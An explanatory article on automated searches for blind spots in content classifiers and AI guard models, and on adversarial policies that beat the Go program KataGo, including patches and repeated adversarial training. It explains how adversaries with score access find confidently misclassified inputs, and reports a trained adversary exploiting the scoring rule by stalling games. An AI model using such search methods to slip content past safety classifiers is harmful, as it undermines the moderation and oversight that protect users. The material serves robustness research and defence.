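# Automated search for blind spots in content classifiers

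## What is a blind spot in a content classifier?

A content classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates whether a piece of text, an image or a video breaks a rule. Social networks use classifiers to find hate speech, nudity or threats in posts. Companies that offer AI chatbots use similar models, called guard models, to check what users send in and what the chatbot sends back. A blind spot is a narrow kind of input on which a classifier fails nearly every time, even if it does well on average. Ordinary testing tends to miss blind spots, so researchers look for them by automated search, in which a program tries inputs on the classifier and uses the results to decide what to try next.

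### From labelled examples to a verdict

Engineers usually build a classifier by collecting examples, asking people to label each one as violating or harmless, and training a model to reproduce the labels. The written policy isn't used in training. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains, the model has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. If nobody labelled any examples of an unusual form of hate speech, or if the harmful examples happen to share an irrelevant feature, the model can learn a rule that matches the policy on the training data but not elsewhere.

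Gpt-oss-safeguard, by contrast, is a reasoning model that receives the policy as text together with the content, so a developer can change the policy without retraining the model. But OpenAI wrote in the accompanying technical report, *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still do better.

Either design can give a platform a numerical score. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) formalizes the task as estimating the probability that content C violates policy P, then comparing that probability with a threshold τ between 0 and 1. Engineers choose τ to reach error rates they accept, using labelled examples kept out of training. If τ is 0.8, the platform removes a post scoring 0.83 and keeps one scoring 0.79, despite their similar scores.

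A harmful post that scores below the threshold is a false negative, and a harmless post that scores above it is a false positive. Raising the threshold usually means fewer false positives and more false negatives. Two measures keep track of this:

precision = harmful posts flagged ÷ all posts flagged

recall = harmful posts flagged ÷ all harmful posts

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is nearly useless here. Google explains in its introductory machine-learning course that if 1% of the items are positive, a model that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

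Precision is the easier of the two to measure, because a platform only has to recheck a sample of what it removed. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Those figures don't count harmful posts that stayed up. Social Media Today's *Meta Outlines Latest Data on Content Removals and Fake Accounts*, which discussed an earlier edition, objected that a company that removes far less content will make fewer mistaken removals.

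Measuring recall requires labelling a random sample of all posts, to find the harmful ones that nobody flagged. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) could do this in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* because the social network Bluesky publishes its moderation labels. They checked 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. Then they read 1,000 random posts and judged 4.5 times as many of them harmful as Bluesky had, which gives a recall of 0.222. Bluesky combines automated labelling with human review, so the figures describe the whole operation and not a single model, and 1,000 random posts give only a rough estimate. A random sample is enough to reveal a gap that large, whereas blind spots are a problem for classifiers whose recall already looks good.

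### Which mistakes count

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 95%. The 5% of harmful posts that it misses will be a mixture.

Some of a classifier's misses are scattered, meaning the missed posts have nothing in common that a person could name. The classifier might miss a sarcastic threat and a garbled insult, for example. If somebody collected a hundred more posts resembling any one of these misses, the classifier would flag most of them.

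Other misses score close to the threshold. For example, a classifier might score a post 0.74 when the threshold is 0.8, and a score that close is a warning. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) calls such cases "known unknowns", a phrase borrowed from Donald Rumsfeld. A platform can send everything in the doubtful range to human reviewers, and engineers can label those posts first when they retrain, a standard technique called active learning.

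Some harmful posts score close to zero. Attenberg and colleagues used Rumsfeld's phrase "unknown unknowns" for cases like these, in which the model is confident and wrong. Confidence here means how near the model's score is to either end of the scale. Reviewers don't see these posts, because a score near zero gives them no reason to look.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) illustrates how such errors arise with a classifier that has to tell cats from dogs. All the dogs in its training photographs are black, and all the cats are white or brown. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the model may come to rely on colour and ignore noses and whiskers. A model that does this will label white dogs as cats with high confidence. White dogs are a blind spot because the model gets them wrong consistently.

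Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that errors with this sort of cause cluster in particular regions of the input space. There is some evidence for this. Attenberg and colleagues paid people to find web pages that a hate-speech classifier and an adult-content classifier got wrong, then trained a new model on those pages alone to tell the harmful from the harmless. The new model did well, which would be hard to explain if the errors were unrelated. This was a small 2011 experiment on two classifiers, but it shows that confident errors can have a structure that another model can learn.

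A blind spot is a kind of input that a classifier usually gets wrong, whereas an unknown unknown is a single confident error. Even an excellent classifier makes some confident errors. If its scores are well calibrated, one in twenty of the posts it scores at 0.95 for harm will be harmless. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) therefore argues that the search should target errors that occur more often than the scores imply. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tests nine guard models on twelve benchmarks and reports that they tended to be overconfident. A platform that sends reviewers only the posts with uncertain scores therefore gets less protection than it expects.

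Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, offer a formal definition. A blind spot is a set of images Ψ, drawn from a dataset D, that shares a concept a person can understand and on which the classifier f performs significantly worse than on the rest:

p(f, Ψ) ≪ p(f, D∖Ψ)

where p is some measure of performance such as recall. Both halves of the definition are needed. Anyone can sweep a classifier's mistakes into a heap and report that the error rate in the heap is 100%, but a heap of mistakes is not a kind of input, and nobody could predict from it which post will fail next.

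The formula does not include confidence, but for moderation it makes sense to reserve "blind spot" for confident failures. If the posts in a category all scored just under the threshold, a slightly lower threshold or a longer review queue would catch them; neither would catch posts that score 0.02. Usage varies, and Aroyo and Paritosh (2021), in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, use the term "weak spots" and include low-confidence cases.

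### Twenty posts in twenty thousand

A classifier can have high overall recall despite a blind spot. Suppose 20 of 20,000 harmful posts follow a pattern that the classifier always misses. If it catches 95% of the other 19,980, or 18,981 posts, its overall recall is 18,981 ÷ 20,000, or about 94.9%.

Without the blind spot, recall would have been 95%, a tenth of a percentage point higher. Chance alone shifts a recall figure measured on 20,000 posts by more than that. Reading through the posts the classifier missed would not help much either, because only 20 of the 1,019 belong to the pattern.

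Now suppose that word gets around and 2,000 of the 20,000 harmful posts adopt the pattern. The classifier catches 95% of the remaining 18,000, which is 17,100, and recall falls to 85.5%. Missed posts rise from 1,019 to 2,900. Nobody has touched the classifier in the meantime. In general, if a share q of harmful posts follows a pattern that the classifier never catches, and r is its recall on everything else, then

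overall recall = (1 − q) × r

A test set fixes q at its value on the day the posts were collected. People who write harmful posts can change q at any time, and they have a reason to raise it once they know about the pattern.

The same thing happens when nobody is trying to cheat. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important groups of cases, which did not show in the overall figures. Large groups dominate an average, so a model can do very badly on a small group without changing the average much.

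### Harmless content that always gets flagged

The examples so far concern harmful posts that get through, but a classifier can also have a blind spot that makes it block harmless content. The best-documented case is AutoMod, the chat filter on the live-streaming site Twitch. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent it messages on private test channels. AutoMod blocked up to 89.5% of harmless examples that used sensitive words to teach or encourage, which Twitch's guidelines permit. It also let through up to 94% of the hateful messages in some datasets. When the team added slurs to those messages, AutoMod removed every one.

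Both results suggest that AutoMod uses a shortcut, responding largely to particular words much as the imaginary cat-and-dog classifier responds to colour. This would explain why it blocks harmless messages that contain those words and misses hateful messages that don't. The misses are too broad to be a blind spot in the strict sense, because a tool that overlooks most hateful messages already performs poorly on average. The blocked teaching messages fit the definition better, because a person can say in a few words what they have in common.

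This sort of failure doesn't show up in overall precision, just as the other doesn't show up in overall recall. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts at 91% precision, so 9,000 removals are mistakes. If the classifier flags every post in a small support group, and those posts account for 50 of the mistakes, the group has lost its whole conversation but precision is still 91%.

### What the searcher can see

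How hard a blind spot is to find depends on how much the adversary (the person or program searching for it) can learn about the target model. Researchers call this query access and divide it into levels.

With white-box access, the adversary has the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. It can use them to compute gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would affect the score, and so find promising changes without guessing.

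An adversary with grey-box access can run any input through the model and read the output, but cannot see the weights. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) uses the term this way for an attacker who could query the Go program's neural network on any position. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) keeps the definition and specifies that the attacker cannot take gradients through the network. For a content classifier, grey-box access means seeing the score. If a small edit to a post lowers its score from 0.97 to 0.90, the adversary knows the edit helped, even though the classifier still flags the post.

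An adversary with black-box access, like an ordinary user of a social network, sees only whether the post went up. An edit that lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.90 looks the same as an edit that did nothing, so the adversary gets no useful signal until some version of the post crosses the threshold.

Researchers use the terms "black box" and "grey box" differently. The American standards agency NIST (2025) defines grey box as any partial knowledge between the two extremes, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters. It counts an adversary with only query access as black box, and its description of query access includes confidence scores as well as labels. A moderation service that returns scores to its customers would therefore be black box under NIST's definition and grey box under the Go researchers'. The Go researchers' usage is more helpful for classifiers, because whether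 an adversary can see scores makes a large difference to how it can search.

### Why a bigger test set is not enough

Testing on more data is a slow way to find blind spots, because harmful content is rare and any particular blind spot is far rarer. Attenberg and colleagues describe a case where fewer than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech and the classifier is right about 95% of pages in each class. (They write "95% error rate", but their figures are only consistent with 95% accuracy.) Reviewers would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hate-speech page that the classifier had labeled harmless, and those pages would include about 1,000 harmless ones that it had flagged.

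A 0.1% rate of harmful posts is realistic. Meta puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07% to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. In the twenty-post example, one harmful post in a thousand follows the pattern, so at a 0.1% rate the pattern appears in one post per million. Reviewers who wanted ten examples, perhaps enough to notice the resemblance, would have to label ten million random posts. Sampling more heavily from posts with uncertain scores finds errors faster, but it misses the errors in a blind spot, because the classifier scores those posts confidently.

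An automated search makes or selects its own inputs and uses the classifier's response to each one to choose what to try next. The effort needed to find a pattern therefore depends on how easily the search can reach it, and hardly at all on how many people are currently posting it. A search can even find a pattern that nobody has used yet. The content must keep its true label throughout, because if the edits turn a threat into a harmless remark, a low score is correct.

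The search finds failures but doesn't measure how often they occur, so its results can mislead. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly classifies 90% of images showing zebras with people. A method that returns only the misclassified 10% could persuade its user that the classifier fails on every such image. To estimate the failure rate, someone can describe what the failures seem to have in common, sample new inputs that fit the description without consulting the classifier, and count how many it gets wrong.

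## How did adversarial policy search find blind spots in Go programs?

The best-known blind spots found by automated search are in programs that play the board game Go. Games suit this kind of search because the rules determine who won, so nobody has to judge whether a failure is real. The search produces an adversarial policy, an agent trained only to beat one fixed opponent, which games researchers call the victim.

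### A robot that wins lying down

The method began with simulated robots. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) used humanoid robots that other researchers had trained to compete in pairs. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Both had trained for at least 680 million time steps by self-play, in which agents improve by playing against copies or older versions of each other. The team kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, rewarding wins and penalizing losses and draws.

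Freezing one player makes the problem much easier because the other no longer faces an opponent that keeps changing. The frozen player becomes part of the environment, so a standard reinforcement learning algorithm (one that learns by trial and error from rewards) can look for whatever behaviour wins most often. The adversary needed to see the runner's actions but not its weights.

The new blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It never stood up. Instead, it dropped to the ground in a contorted pose, and the runner fell over without any contact.

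To find out why, the team blindfolded the runner by replacing its view of the blocker with a fixed starting position. Against a normal blocker, the blindfolded runner lost 78% of its games, compared with 47% when it could see. Against the adversary, it won 99%, so seeing the adversary had made the runner fall. A blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, so an unfamiliar sight alone was not enough.

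The search did not always work this well. In a sumo game, where a player that falls over loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of its games against two others, fewer than ordinary opponents won.

Retraining the runner against the first adversary cut that adversary's win rate to about 10%. The team then repeated the search against the retrained runner. The new adversary won at least as often as the old one had, this time by lying where the runner would trip over it.

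All of these games have a winner and a loser, and the method relies on that. In a cooperative game, an adversary rewarded for the team's failure can just refuse to do its share. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) shows this in a coin-collecting game, where a plain adversary collected no coins and every victim scored zero, so the test revealed nothing about the victims' weaknesses. When the researchers constrained the adversary to play rationally, it found real weaknesses. In another cooperative game, scored on a different scale, one victim scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with the adversary, because it relied on both agents moving around each other clockwise. The constraint serves the same purpose as requiring an edited post to keep its true label.

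### Training an opponent for KataGo

The robots were poor athletes, so their weaknesses were not very surprising. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and nine others, applied the method to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

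KataGo's neural network mainly outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning. Playing straight from the policy, KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Normally it also runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and uses the network to choose which ones to follow and to evaluate them. Each step of this search is called a visit. The team estimated that KataGo overtakes the best humans at around 128 visits per move and is far stronger than them at 4,096.

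The network learned by playing about 57 million games against itself. The team expected this to make it hard to attack, since self-play tends to expose easy exploits, which training then removes.

In a training procedure called victim-play, the adversary plays against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary learns only from data from its own turns. If it also learned from KataGo's turns, it would learn to imitate KataGo rather than exploit it.

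The adversary also runs a tree search, and for that it has to predict KataGo's replies. A program in self-play can use its own network for both sides, because both sides are the same player. The adversary's network would be a bad guide to what KataGo will do. So at KataGo's turns the adversarial search draws the reply from KataGo's own policy, which grey-box access allows. At the adversary's turns it follows the move c with the highest value of

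V(c) + α × P(c) × √(N − 1) ÷ (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average estimated value of the positions explored after c, and P(c) is the probability that the adversary's network gives to c. N and n(c) count the positions explored so far from the current position and from c, excluding those where it is KataGo's turn, unless the game has ended there. The first term favours moves with a high average value. The second favours moves that have a high probability under the network and that the search has seldom tried. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

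This search models KataGo as always playing directly from its policy, which is wrong whenever KataGo also searches. A recursive variant runs KataGo's own search at each of KataGo's turns. It is accurate, but it multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses, so the team mostly used the version that takes less computation.

The adversary started from random weights because grey-box access rules out copying KataGo's. A random start also encourages exploration, whereas a copy might just become a slightly better KataGo. However, a random player loses practically every game, which gives it little to learn from. KataGo's network design helps because it includes extra training targets, such as which player will end up owning each point, and the adversary can learn to predict these even from games it loses.

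The other remedy was a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents. KataGo's developers publish networks from every stage of its training, so the adversary could begin against an early, weak one and move to the next after winning more than half its games. In the longer of the team's two main runs, the adversary reached the strongest network, which then used more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

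### The pass attack

The first run produced an adversary that won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network playing without search. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 GPU. The team estimated that training KataGo took at least 15,881 V100 days, so the adversary needed at most 0.13% as much compute.

The adversary took one corner of the board, left the rest to KataGo, scattered a few stones in KataGo's area and passed. KataGo usually passed too, and the game ended. The matches used a version of the Tromp–Taylor rules, a standard ruleset for computer Go, under which an empty region counts for a player only if it touches that player's stones and no others. The scattered stones touched nearly all the empty space in KataGo's area, so that space counted for neither player, and the adversary's corner was enough to win.

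In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the three in which it did not. After its last move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move from losing by 86.

Two human players would have agreed that the scattered stones could not escape capture, removed them, and scored the game as a win for KataGo. Some Go players therefore doubted that this was a real exploit, according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023). In a forum discussion of the result, *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, one commenter argued that KataGo was playing the way its human users want it to. One of the researchers replied that the network receives the ruleset as part of its input, that it had trained under these rules,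 and that it would not have won these games under any comparable ruleset it had ever used. The team had also switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass early to please human opponents.

That reply seems right that this was an error, but it was not a very important one. As another commenter pointed out, hardly anyone runs KataGo with so little search, and adding a little more fixes the problem. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate dropped to 15%, or 88% if the adversary used the compute-heavy recursive search. At 16 visits, even the recursive search won only 8% of games.

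The team then blocked the attack with a hand-written rule. It forbids KataGo from passing until its only remaining legal moves are inside territory that it could not lose even if its opponent moved any number of times in a row. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against this version. The patch weakened KataGo slightly. With neither side searching, the patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one.

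The patch also created a new weakness. Go has standoffs, called seki, in which whichever player moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. The patched KataGo could not pass, so it had to make the losing move. The team trained another adversary, starting from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, that repeatedly set up these standoffs. It beat the patched program this way but lost to the unpatched one.

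### The cyclic attack

Next, the team repeated the main search from random weights against the patched program. The new adversary never won by getting KataGo to pass. It used 600 visits per move in all the matches below.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | no search | 1,000 | 100% |
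| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only fifty games, so it could be off by a dozen points either way. Still, KataGo lost most of them while using ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware.

To win, the adversary places a small group in an area where KataGo is strong and gets KataGo to surround it with stones that link into a closed loop. The adversary then slowly surrounds the loop from outside and captures all of it. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network miscounts the liberties of a group that connects back to itself.

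*Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, describes one such game. By move 9, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human in the same position would also have been well ahead. The adversary started the small group at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that someone with a few months of experience might have found. In another game, its estimate went from 91% to under 1%, back above 99%, and up and down once more before the adversary captured the ring at move 273.

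In most of the games that the adversary won, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until just before the capture. A content classifier makes the same kind of confident error when it scores a threat near zero.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, reviewed games from successive stages of the adversary's training and found no consistent strategy early on. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was capturing large groups that had few liberties left. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The ring strategy became dominant at around 270 million steps. The adversary began to beat a searching KataGo reliably only near 500 million steps, as it shifted to traps that take longer to close. In 25 games against a version with little search, KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 6.4 moves before the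 capture. Against the ten-million-visit version the average was 8.4, because a deeper search looks further ahead and the fatal mistake has to come earlier.

More search helps KataGo up to a point. In eight of ten losing positions that Pelrine picked from games at 1,600 visits, KataGo found a winning move with 500,000 visits. But in five positions from games at one million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

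Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 processor-days, far more than the pass adversary and about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developers later added ring positions to its training, but according to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* new adversaries still beat the retrained program.

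### Beginners can beat the adversary

A program that beat KataGo by playing better Go would not reveal a blind spot, so the team wanted evidence that its adversaries were winning because of a specific weakness. One sign was that the adversaries took little compute to train. Another was non-transitivity, which means that A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C, as in rock-paper-scissors.

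Tony Wang, a novice at Go, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the pass adversary by over 250 points in each game. The team also put the cyclic adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and earned a beginner's rank. So beginners can beat an adversary that beats KataGo, even though KataGo beats professionals.

One flaw in the test is that the adversary's search treated its human opponents as KataGo, so it predicted their replies badly. The team doubted that a better model of its opponents would have changed the results, because the adversary also did badly against some other versions of KataGo. One early KataGo network, much weaker than the final one, was surprisingly hard for it to beat, apparently because that network makes many unnecessary defensive moves and some of them happen to save the ring.

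### Other programs and a human player

The team also ran the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program, and the adversary's search still assumed that the opponent was KataGo. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer, a team member said the adversary had won these games by capturing rings. Wu added that he had tried test positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, and that all three badly misjudged ring-shaped groups.

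Human players did better than the adversary at carrying the attack over to other programs. Pelrine, whom the Financial Times described as one level below the top amateur ranking, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, beat KataGo and Leela Zero, each playing at 100,000 visits per move. According to *Human games*, another page on the project's website, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then playing on the public server. He also captured the ring in the fifteenth, but the program had enough points left to win. He beat the same program again after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would let a professional beat practically anyone.

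For somebody looking for blind spots, the important thing is that Pelrine could learn the strategy the search had found. A blind spot has to be a kind of input that a person can describe, and Pelrine could use the description "a large group that forms a ring" to produce new failures in programs that the search had never touched. One commenter on the explainer objected that this was hardly a human victory, since a computer had found the strategy at great expense, and that may be fair as a matter of credit.

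### What a trained adversary measures

Game theorists measure how badly a player could lose with a quantity called exploitability. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The game value, v\*, is what a player gets if both sides play perfectly. The best response to a policy π, written b(π), is whichever opponent does the most damage to π. The weakness of π is then

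v\* − v(π, b(π))

where v(π, b(π)) is the average result of π against that worst opponent.

Nobody can calculate this for Go, because finding the exact best response means working through the whole tree of possible games, and Go has roughly 10^170 decision points. A trained adversary is a substitute for the best response. By definition, it can't do more damage, so the gap it opens is a lower bound on the true one.

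For example, if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players alternate colours, then v\* is 0.5. Unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits won 2.7% of its games against the cyclic adversary, so its exploitability is at least 0.5 − 0.027 = 0.473, out of a maximum of 0.5.

A failed search is much less informative about exploitability than a successful one. The patched KataGo won all 1,000 games against the pass adversary, so those games put no positive lower bound on its exploitability. A second search then found an adversary that won every game against the same program playing without tree search. The patched program had been just as exploitable before anyone found the ring attack.

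Timbers and colleagues tested how much of a player's exploitability a learned adversary finds when the true amount is known. In two small games, their neural-network version found between 86% and 97% of it. In a much larger poker game, they compared it with local best response, an older method that relies on hand-written poker knowledge. Against a player that always calls, the learned adversary found 69% of the true exploitability and the older method found 99%. Against a player that acts at random, the learned adversary found 99% and the older method found 65%.

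Poker researchers already had reason to distrust match results between strong players. *DeepStack* (2017), which describes a poker program, notes that two strategies can tie against each other yet differ enormously in exploitability. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) tested leading programs with local best response, including the second- and third-placed entries in that year's competition, and found all of them substantially more exploitable than a player who folds every hand.

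But exploitability does not measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program that loses only to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also looking at how much training an adversary needs. By that measure, the rule against passing did make KataGo harder to beat, since the second adversary took about a hundred times as much compute to train as the first, although much of the extra compute went to practice against versions of KataGo that search.

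## Did patching the Go programs work?

KataGo's developers began patching the ring weakness in December 2022 by adding ring positions to the program's training. Tom Tseng and four colleagues, all but one of whom had worked on the original attack, tested that patch and two others in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* They trained new adversaries against each patched program, because a patch that stops an old attack may not stop a new one. These new attacks, which researchers call adaptive attacks, beat all three patched programs.

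### Why Go looked like an easy case

The team chose Go partly because such a problem seemed unusually easy to fix there. KataGo plays far better than any human, so a general lack of skill can't explain its failures. An adversary has at most a few hundred legal moves each turn, whereas someone trying to get a post past a classifier can write anything.

In some tasks, such as classifying images, making a model harder to fool can reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Go has no such conflict in principle, because one side's gain is the other's loss, and a perfect player of such a game would also be impossible to exploit.

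The ring attack was also a clear target. People can recognize it, copy it and explain to a novice how to stop it, so a superhuman program ought to be able to learn to recognize and stop it. The original KataGo had room for improvement because nobody had designed it to resist this kind of attack.

### Three yardsticks

A Go program will always lose some games to a stronger opponent, so the team defined a successful patch using three measures.

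A Go program is human-robust if it makes no game-losing blunders that a person would avoid. The precise definition assumes an all-knowing observer who can interrupt the game at any move and let a human of ordinary skill decide instead. The program fails if there is any move at which the human, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better. The human must do better intentionally because a bad habit can help by luck. For example, some beginners waste moves capturing stones that are already doomed, which may happen to break up an attack, but they would stop doing it as they improved.

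The training-compute robustness of a program π at level p is the smallest amount of compute that can train an adversary to win at least a share 1 − p of its games against π, while using no more compute per move than π. Experiments can only put an upper limit on this quantity, since a better search might find an adversary that takes less compute to train. At the 50% level, the limit is never higher than the compute needed to train π, because an equal program would win half its games against π. With white-box access, the attacker needs no training compute because it can copy π's weights.

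Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the program's results improve when it searches more. The team's baseline was the program's record against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. If extra search helps less against an adversary than against the copy, the program has trouble correcting its mistakes.

### Adding ring positions to the training games

From December 2022, KataGo started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the ring attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players contributed other examples.

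This worked against the original adversary, which no longer won any games against KataGo's December 2023 network. But the team then fine-tuned the adversary by continuing its training against newer KataGo networks, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. The fine-tuning used 8% as much compute as the defence. The 92% win rate probably comes from games with fairly shallow search, because a fine-tuned adversary won 65% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 27% when it used 65,536. It still won by capturing rings, but almost always with the same shape inside the ring, which suggests that the patch had left it fewer ways to win.

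To look for a different attack, the team started another adversary from an early stage of the original training run, before the ring strategy had appeared. This adversary found the gift attack, which won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. The team considers that network already superhuman at 64 visits.

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. It then can't capture one stone back, because a rule called superko forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position. The adversary sets up the position so that the gift saves one of its own groups that should have died. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves that the rule forbids. Even without the rule, the gift wouldn't have helped KataGo.

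*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes one of these games. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It began offering stones at move 206, harmlessly at first, but then revived one dead group at move 344 and another at move 366, when it lost its lead.

Any automated search may exploit its scoring rule instead of finding a real weakness, and the search for this adversary nearly did. During training, the adversary learned to drag games out to a limit of 900 moves, when the software scored the board as it stood. The researchers worried that it would learn to stall in positions that looked won but would be lost if play continued. They started counting unfinished games as losses, and the share of games reaching the limit fell from 59% to 22%. A larger penalty brought it down to zero.

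In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both new attacks to the training data. By May, the fine-tuned ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits. The ring patch took effect faster than the first patch, which had needed several hundred million training steps.

So the team fine-tuned another adversary, this time against the May 2024 network. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536 by making KataGo form a bigger ring. The fine-tuning took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute KataGo's training had used by then, but the adversary it started from had already taken 3,378 GPU-days to train.

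The higher win rate does not show that KataGo became easier to beat between December and May, because the big-ring adversary also did better than its predecessor against the December network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits compared with 27%. The team guesses that the earlier search had settled on a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve. Pelrine also had more success with the big-ring attack when he copied both by hand. He needed more than 20 attempts to win with the narrow attack at 512 visits, but won with the big-ring attack on his third try at 4,096.

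### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers could train against an attack only after they found it or someone else reported it. The team's second patch automated this process. It trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained that adversary to beat the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. When KataGo was training, 18% of its games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play, a much larger share of adversarial games than in the official patch.

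In every round, KataGo was soon winning more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, though it seldom reached 100%. The final version also lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier adversaries. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used to train KataGo, so defending against a fixed attack took much less compute than finding new ones.

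The program lost some general strength as it became more robust. When both sides used 4,096 visits per move, the original KataGo won 66% of games against the final patched version. This program apparently faced a trade-off between strength and robustness, though a perfect player might not.

The ninth adversary, trained after the last round of defence, won 59% of games against the final version at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had never practised against more than 512. All the adversaries in the series captured rings, and they differed mainly in details such as the size and shape of the small group inside the ring. A person who can stop one of these attacks could almost certainly stop them all, but KataGo had to learn the variations more or less separately.

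The ninth adversary had an advantage because it descended from the ones KataGo had been playing against. To test adversaries without that advantage, the team trained two with no access to KataGo's intermediate versions. One began from the same early stage as the gift adversary. It leaves many of its stones where KataGo could capture them immediately, and builds its trap around the bamboo joint, a pattern of two pairs of stones with a gap between them that is normally a strong connection. After training with less than 5% of the compute used for the final KataGo, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

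The other outsider started from the original ring adversary and, for unknown reasons, passes on its first few moves. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, it won 91.5% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

The ninth adversary shows that nine rounds of training had not made KataGo safe when it searches deeply. The outsiders behind these two results had just not found the remaining weakness. Progress in searches for weaknesses is also hard to predict. The original ring adversary became reliable against deep search only late in its training, so a stalled run might have succeeded if it had continued.

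### A different kind of network

The third patch used a vision transformer to test whether the network's design contributed to the weakness. KataGo and the other Go programs that the ring attack had beaten used convolutional networks, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. A ring can stretch across most of the board, and a vision transformer can relate any part of the board to any other within a single layer.

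The team trained a Go program with a vision transformer from scratch, by self-play. They estimated that at 32,768 visits it was comparable in strength to the best professionals. At 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professional players. *Vision transformer*, the project's page on this experiment, notes that the one loss followed a complicated corner opening that had troubled earlier Go programs, and that the program won the rematch after its opponent agreed to avoid that opening.

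The original ring adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of its games against this program at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program by hand, using a ring. These results show that the problem is not limited to convolutional networks, but the team did not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would avoid it.

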